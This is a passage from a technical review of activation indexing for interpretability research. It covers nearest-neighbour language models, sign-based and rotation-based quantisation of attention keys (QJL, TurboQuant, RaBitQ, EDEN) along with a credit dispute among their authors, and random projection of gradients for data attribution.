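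The lists cover only the features the SAE has learned. If it has no feature for legal text, or splits the concept among many features, no single list contains all the legal text. The SAE may also give a weakly present feature an activation of zero, and keeping only the strongest features per token would drop more of the weak ones. Researchers can search an index of full activations for any direction, including one they think of later.

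In the detection test, the SAE scored 0.704 even though its own feature labels had defined the concepts. This suggests that a feature's list can be an unreliable guide to the concept in its label, although the label may be at fault rather than the feature. Researchers could keep both kinds of index, using the lists for features they trust and full activations for everything else.

### Nearest-neighbour language models

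Researchers were searching activations on this scale before HARP, but to predict text rather than interpret models. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) stored 103 million activations from a model's training text, each with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system found the 1,024 nearest activations and combined the words that had followed them with the model's own prediction. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 18.65 to 16.12.

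"Generalization through Memorization: Nearest Neighbor Language Models" compresses each activation from 1,024 numbers to a 64-byte code. Perplexity on validation text was 16.5 with distances estimated from the codes, and 16.06 with distances to the retrieved neighbours recomputed at full precision. The choice of activation mattered more. Perplexity rose from 16.06 to 17.06 when the activation was taken just before a layer normalization step in the last layer instead of just after it.

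He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found that reading the full vectors from disk limited the system to less than one token per second, compared with 277 when it used only the codes. They also shortened the activations with PCA. Keeping 256–512 of the 1,024 dimensions worked as well as the full vectors or better, but performance dropped considerably with fewer than 256.

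More accurate nearest-neighbour search does not always improve a language model's predictions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found lower perplexity with approximate search than with exact search. The search errors may have helped for reasons other than finding better neighbours, so an interpretability tool would not necessarily benefit from them.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested the method on larger models, building collections of up to 610 million activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. A collection containing Wikipedia text lowered Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia from 9.70 to 9.32, but one made from mathematics textbooks raised it to 10.37. As with HARP and the congressional bills, the index had to contain relevant text to help. The method improved results on many tasks that depend on recognising familiar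 patterns, but usually not on reasoning tasks. Even when the correct answer was among the neighbours, the models often failed to give it.

Other successors use the method for different purposes or try to replace it. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses the method to test whether access to stored examples makes models better at judging the grammar of sentences with rare words. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains a small network to imitate the search, which avoids storing the activations. It cites a collection of nearly 500 GB for the smallest GPT-2 model.

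*DReSD* (Gritta, Xue and Lampouras, 2025) speeds up text generation with nearest-neighbour search. It finds stored activations similar to the model's current one and proposes the tokens that followed them. The model then checks several proposed tokens at once. The collections hold 19–57 million activations from Llama 2 models, and PCA reduces each activation from 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions to 64.

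Those 64 components contain only 30–40% of the variance, yet the retrieval score was 93.6 out of 100. Doubling the number of components raised the score to only 94.2 and barely changed the share of proposed tokens that the model accepted. The score appears to measure whether a search finds an activation's own entry, which is easier than finding its true neighbours. A random projection to 64 dimensions would have a typical error of 12.5%. PCA avoids that random error by discarding the remaining directions, which does little harm when the goal is to guess the next few tokens. But a researcher searching for one narrow feature would not find it if its direction lay outside the 64 components.

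## Random projection of attention keys and gradients

Random projection is an established technique for searching attention keys and the gradients that link a language model's behaviour to its training examples. Both searches rank stored vectors by inner product, as a direction query does. But attention keys have many fewer dimensions than activations, and gradients have vastly more.

### Attention as a search

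Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each head uses a key vector and a value vector for every token. To process a new token, a head computes a query vector q and takes its inner product with every stored key u. The softmax function raises e to each of these inner products and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights.

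The stored vectors take up a lot of memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens take about 13 GB at 16 bits per number. Most quantisation methods divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scale and an offset for each block, which adds one or two bits per number. Zandieh, Daliri and Han (2024), in *QJL*, avoid this overhead by keeping only signs:

- Draw one k × d matrix S of Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and use it for every key.
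- For each key u, compute Su and store the sign of each entry, along with the length ‖u‖.
- For each query q, compute Sq and keep it at full precision.
- Estimate ⟨q, u⟩ as √(π/2) × (‖u‖/k) × ⟨Sq, sign(Su)⟩.

The estimate is correct on average. Suppose q and u are unit vectors with inner product c, so that q is cu plus a part orthogonal to u. For a row s of S, the inner product of s with the orthogonal part is independent of the sign of ⟨s, u⟩, so its contribution averages to zero. The part along u contributes c|⟨s, u⟩|, which averages c√(2/π). Multiplying by the factor √(π/2) gives c.

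Zandieh and colleagues conclude that reducing the keys to signs loses no accuracy, but this is true only for fairly similar vectors. The typical error is √((π/2 − c²)/k), compared with √((1 + c²)/k) for an ordinary Gaussian projection. Signs are therefore more accurate when the cosine is above about 0.53 in size, and up to 25% less accurate below that, where most comparisons in a large index fall. Their guarantee is also slightly too optimistic. It asks for

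k ≥ (4/3) × (1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε²

to keep the error below ε‖q‖‖u‖ except with probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, this gives k = 777, but for orthogonal vectors the true failure probability at that k is 2.6%.

### Angles from signs

An index can go further and reduce the query to signs as well. This older technique, sign hashing, recovers the angle between two vectors from the share of their signs that differ. Each row of S defines a boundary through the origin, and the two signs differ when the boundary separates the vectors. In the plane that contains both vectors, the boundary is a line in a random direction. It separates vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so

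θ ≈ π × (share of differing signs)

If a third of the signs differ, the angle is about 60° and the cosine about 0.5. The *ruvector_rabitq* library on docs.rs estimates cosines this way and counts matching signs 64 at a time, which takes very little computation. Taking the cosine of an estimated angle introduces a small bias, but a search can skip the cosine and rank vectors by how many signs differ.

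The next table compares these options at k = 512 for two nearly orthogonal vectors.

| Stored vector | Query | Bits per stored vector | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | Full precision | 8,192 | 4.4% |
| Signs | Full precision | 512 | 5.5% |
| Signs | Signs | 512 | 6.9% |

Keeping only the signs of the stored vectors reduces storage by 15/16 and raises the error by a quarter. Using all 8,192 bits for signs would lower the error to 1.4%, but would require k = 8,192 projected dimensions, more than twice the width of a Gemma 2 activation.

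In their attention experiments, Zandieh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at 3 bits per number, using less than a fifth of the original memory. If the keys are stored at that rate, with one bit per projected coordinate, they have about three projected coordinates for every original one. The random matrix would then make the keys longer, and the memory saving would come entirely from storing only the sign of each coordinate.

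### Rotating before rounding

*TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this projection with a random rotation. A rotation keeps all d dimensions and preserves every inner product exactly, so this step doesn't rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The method saves storage only by rounding each rotated coordinate to a few bits.

The rotation makes the rounding easier. TurboQuant first stores a vector's length and scales the vector to length one. After the rotation, each coordinate follows a nearly Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, whatever the original vector looked like. A vector with all its length in one coordinate, an extreme case of a massive activation, becomes 3,584 coordinates that are typically about 0.017 in size. The same rounding levels therefore suit every vector and don't have to be learned from data. They are ±0.80/√d with one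 bit, and ±0.45/√d and ±1.51/√d with two bits.

For a vector x of length one, a reconstruction x̂ from b bits per coordinate has an expected squared error of

E‖x − x̂‖² ≤ (√3π/2)/4^b ≈ 2.7/4^b

Zandieh and colleagues prove that no method using b bits per coordinate can guarantee a mean squared error below 1/4^b for every unit vector. Their method's mean squared error is about 0.36, 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009 for one to four bits. Each additional bit roughly halves the root-mean-square error, and going from two bits to three adds 50% to the storage. With random projection, halving that error takes four times as many dimensions and four times the storage.

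Rounding also shrinks the estimated inner products. At one bit, it multiplies them by about 0.64, according to the search company Elastic, which sells a competing method. To remove this bias, a second version of TurboQuant rounds with b − 1 bits and applies QJL to the remaining error, using one sign per coordinate. This version's expected squared error for an inner product with a vector y is at most √3π²‖y‖²/(d × 4^b).

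A search may work better with the bias. If rounding shrinks all inner products by nearly the same factor, their ranking stays the same, but the signs from QJL add noise that can change the ranking. In *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026) found more of the true nearest neighbours with the biased version in every setting they tested.

### The dispute with RaBitQ's authors

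RaBitQ, which Jianyang Gao and Cheng Long introduced in 2024, also rotates vectors at random and rounds the coordinates. It rounds to evenly spaced levels and stores a number for each vector that corrects the bias directly. In *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao accuses the TurboQuant team of omitting RaBitQ's rotation from its description of the method, wrongly calling RaBitQ's guarantees "suboptimal", and comparing speeds unfairly. The team ran its own Python translation of RaBitQ on a single processor core, and TurboQuant on an A100 graphics processor.

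This account of the TurboQuant authors' position comes mostly from their critics. Gao quotes their reply that random rotation is a standard technique and that it is "not feasible for us to cite every method" that uses it. According to Gao, they promised to address the complaints about theory and experiments, but only after the conference where they were presenting the paper. BestHub's *TurboQuant’s Alleged Misconduct* reports that they consider running time irrelevant to their main claim.

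The complaint about speed is well supported, because Gao quotes an email in which a TurboQuant author confirms the single-core setup. Calling RaBitQ's guarantee suboptimal seems unjustified. It limits the probability of a large error, and the number of bits it needs is optimal up to a constant factor. RaBitQ's guarantee is closer to what a search over millions of vectors needs than TurboQuant's, which limits the average squared error with explicit constants.

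Work earlier than both TurboQuant and RaBitQ may deserve credit for combining rotation with rounding. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the biased version of TurboQuant is a special case of EDEN, which several of the same researchers published in 2022. EDEN rescales each reconstructed vector, and TurboQuant fixes that scale at 1. EDEN also predates RaBitQ, though it was designed for sending updates between computers that train a model together.

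EDEN's scale can remove the bias without QJL. The table applies the published error rates to inner products at a width of 3,584. For EDEN at two to four bits, the figures come from the standard error of optimal rounding levels.

| Bits per coordinate | TurboQuant with QJL | EDEN, unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09% | 1.26% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 0.71% | 0.32% |
| 4 | 0.36% | 0.16% |

EDEN with two bits is more accurate than TurboQuant with three, as Ben-Basat and colleagues also found in simulations. Using QJL on the remainder wastes much of the last bit.

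Gao and colleagues report that RaBitQ found more true nearest neighbours than either version of TurboQuant on three collections of 100,000 vectors, with 200 to 3,072 dimensions. The gap was largest at two bits. They also measured TurboQuant's quantisation times at up to about a hundred times the published figures. Both groups of critics compared TurboQuant with their own methods, but Gao and colleagues released their code, and the theory supports the main result of Ben-Basat and colleagues.

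### Rotation in search indexes

For an activation index, even one-bit rounding after a rotation is more accurate than projecting to 512 dimensions, and rounding appears to suit wide vectors. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compares RaBitQ, a method of this kind, with product quantisation at similar code lengths. At the lowest bit rate, product quantisation was 29.5 points more accurate on vectors of width 128 and 1.9 points more accurate at 768, but 2.3 points less accurate at 1,024. The collections differ in more than width, so this is only weak evidence that RaBitQ would be more accurate at width 3,584. RaBitQ also needs no training, whereas training took 493 of the 634 seconds needed to build one of the product-quantisation indexes.

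Rotation-based codes also work in cluster and graph indexes, which both avoid comparing the query with every vector. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ*, added RaBitQ to a cluster index in NVIDIA's cuVS library. At about 95% recall, this index handled three times as many queries per second as a leading graph index, without reading the original vectors to re-rank results. Mirrokni (2026), in *GINGER*, describes a graph index from Google that uses a two-level version of TurboQuant. A low-precision part of each code guides the search and the full code ranks the results, using 2.6 times less memory than ordinary floating-point numbers.

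A dense rotation takes 12.8 million multiplications per Gemma 2 activation, seven times as many as projecting to 512 dimensions. Replacing it with the sign flips and Walsh–Hadamard matrix of the fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform reduces this to about 49,000 operations. Ben-Basat and colleagues report that this faster method is nearly as accurate as a true random rotation in practice, though it can fail on specially constructed vectors. *Fast Quantized Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2026) makes a similar substitution in QJL, and in one version adds random noise before taking the signs.

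### How much error attention tolerates

Zandieh and colleagues reported that TurboQuant left quality unchanged at 3.5 bits per number and reduced it slightly at 2.5. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques later tested it on harder tasks, using four models with at least 30 billion parameters. At four bits, accuracy on most benchmarks fell by 1–4 points. At three bits, one reasoning model scored about 20 points lower on difficult mathematics and coding problems.

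TurboQuant also slowed the model, because the system has to convert the stored numbers back to 16 bits before computing attention. It processed 66–80% as much text per second as the uncompressed model. FP8, an eight-bit number format that the hardware supports directly, halved the memory with negligible loss of accuracy and no loss of throughput. TurboQuant did help when memory ran out. Under a burst of requests, the slowest 1% of users waited at least 17 seconds for a first token without compression, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and about 1.3 seconds with FP8.

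Attention can tolerate small errors in its scores because its output is a weighted average. If rounding adds independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ to the scores, the total weight of the irrelevant keys grows by a factor of about e^(σ²/2). The increase is 2% at σ = 0.2, which hardly changes the output, but 65% at σ = 1, where the irrelevant keys begin to outweigh the relevant ones.

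In the attention benchmark closest to a search for a rare feature, the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long text. Gao and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with texts of 4,000 to 104,000 tokens.

| Key storage | RaBitQ | TurboQuant, biased version |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 bits per number | 0.977 | 0.962 |
| 2.5 bits per number | 0.951 | 0.709 |

The uncompressed model scored 0.987, while TurboQuant at 2.5 bits averaged 0.898 on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 0.615 on longer ones. Errors that do little harm in a short text can therefore hide a single relevant item among many others. A search through 26 million activations has several hundred times as many irrelevant items as the longest text in this test.

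However, these bit counts don't transfer directly to activations. At a given number of bits per coordinate, the typical error is proportional to 1/√d, so it is about a fifth as large for a vector of width 3,584 as for this model's keys, which have only 128 coordinates. Two bits per coordinate may therefore be enough for activations even where they are too few for keys. A good result on an attention benchmark cannot confirm this, because a direction query lacks the averaging over value vectors that reduces the effect of errors in attention.

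### Searching training examples by gradient

A gradient lists how quickly a model's loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one tends to lower the loss on the other. Data attribution uses this to trace a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. A gradient has one coordinate per parameter, so storing one for every training example is impractical.

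TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, made such searches more practical by randomly projecting each gradient and computing scores from the shorter vectors. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses the same approach for gradients with about 100 million coordinates. Random projection can compress these gradients by a factor that is impossible for activations, because the k in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not depend on the original width. The next table applies the lemma to 26 million vectors of each kind at ε = 0.2.

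| Stored vectors | Original width | k for all pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B activations | 3,584 | 3,900 | None |
| Gradients of a 100-million-parameter model | 100 million | 3,900 | 26,000-fold |
| Gradients of a 9-billion-parameter model | 9 billion | 3,900 | 2.3-million-fold |

At two bytes per number, the gradients in the second row would take 5.2 million GB before projection and about 200 GB after it, which is slightly more than the activations take at full width. The fact that projection works for gradients is not evidence that it can usefully shorten vectors that start at 3,584 dimensions.

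The size of a dense projection matrix also becomes a problem. For 100 million coordinates and k = 3,900, the matrix has 390 billion entries. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out that even a fast transform can take more computation than calculating the gradient, and proposes compressing gradients by dropout instead.

In a linear layer, each token's contribution to the weight gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the activation entering the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. *LoRIF* (2026) explains that the attribution systems LoGRA and TrackStar use this structure to project the gradient with two small random matrices, one for each vector. For a layer with 3,584 inputs and 3,584 outputs, projecting both vectors to 64 dimensions reduces the gradient to 4,096 numbers. The two matrices have 459,000 entries in total, while a single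 dense matrix with the same output size would have 53 billion.

These systems therefore do project activations at random, but only as one factor of a gradient. The inner product of two single-token gradients is

⟨a, a′⟩ × ⟨e, e′⟩

and the projection estimates both factors. If each pair of vectors is orthogonal, the typical errors multiply to 1/√64 × 1/√64 = 1.6%, the same as for an ordinary projection to 4,096 dimensions. If the two activations are almost identical, the first factor is close to 1 and the error rises to about 12.5%. In models whose activations have an average cosine of 0.99, most pairs of tokens would be in this second situation.

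### When the score contains an inverse matrix

Many attribution methods use a score more complicated than an inner product. Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on one example would change if another example had more weight in training. The score for gradients g and g′ has the form

gᵀC⁻¹g′

where C is a curvature matrix, which describes how the loss bends as the parameters change. A common choice for C is the average of gigiᵀ over all training gradients gi. The inverse increases the weight of directions in which the training gradients vary little.

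Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma doesn't cover this score, because the projected score, (Rg)ᵀ(RCRᵀ)⁻¹(Rg′), projects the matrix C before inverting it. Suppose that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and that R adds the two coordinates. Without projection, the score of (1, 0) with itself is 1, and that of (0, 1) with itself is 100. After projection, both are about 0.99, because R adds the two curvatures and the larger one makes up almost all of the sum.

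Without further adjustment, the projected score is exact for all training gradients if R maps different vectors in the span of C to different points. This requires k to be at least the rank of C. If k is smaller, no guarantee on the relative error is possible. In a model with more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples. An index of 26 million examples would then need about 26 million dimensions, although 3,900 are enough to preserve all distances to within 20%.

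Ridge regularisation, which replaces C with C + λI for some positive λ, greatly reduces this requirement. The necessary k is then of order d_λ/ε², apart from a term for the failure probability, where

d_λ = the sum of μ_j/(μ_j + λ) over all eigenvalues μ_j of C

An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds nearly 1 to this effective dimension, and a much smaller one adds almost nothing. If C has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 4,900 of 0.001, its rank is 5,000, but its effective dimension at λ = 0.1 is about 139. Hu and colleagues prove that Gaussian projections cannot improve on the order of this requirement in the worst case.

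The experiments used three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The error began to fall once k reached about the effective dimension, and a k of 10–100 times the effective dimension was enough for attribution scores close to the best achievable. A larger λ made the projection more accurate, but the λ that gave the most accurate projection did not give the best predictions of the effects of training data.

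Projection also causes a false signal for new examples. Part of a test gradient may be orthogonal to every training gradient. This part should contribute nothing to the score, but after projection it usually contributes an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Projection adds interference to a direction query for the same reason.

The two-sided projections of LoGRA and TrackStar need more dimensions for the same guarantee. Each of the two matrices must be accurate enough on its own, so the total number of dimensions grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the guaranteed error ε takes 16 times as many dimensions.

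Whitening activations before projection, by multiplying each vector by C^(−1/2), avoids the problem with the inverse. The score becomes a plain inner product, so the ordinary guarantee applies. *Under the Influence* estimates the curvature after projection because a matrix with 100 million rows and columns is too large to form or invert. The matrix for Gemma 2 activations has only 3,584 rows and columns, so it can be inverted directly. A searcher who wants to whiten activations should therefore do so before projecting them. If the index contains only projected vectors, whitening them would bring back the same errors as for gradients, and removing those errors completely could take all 3,584 dimensions.
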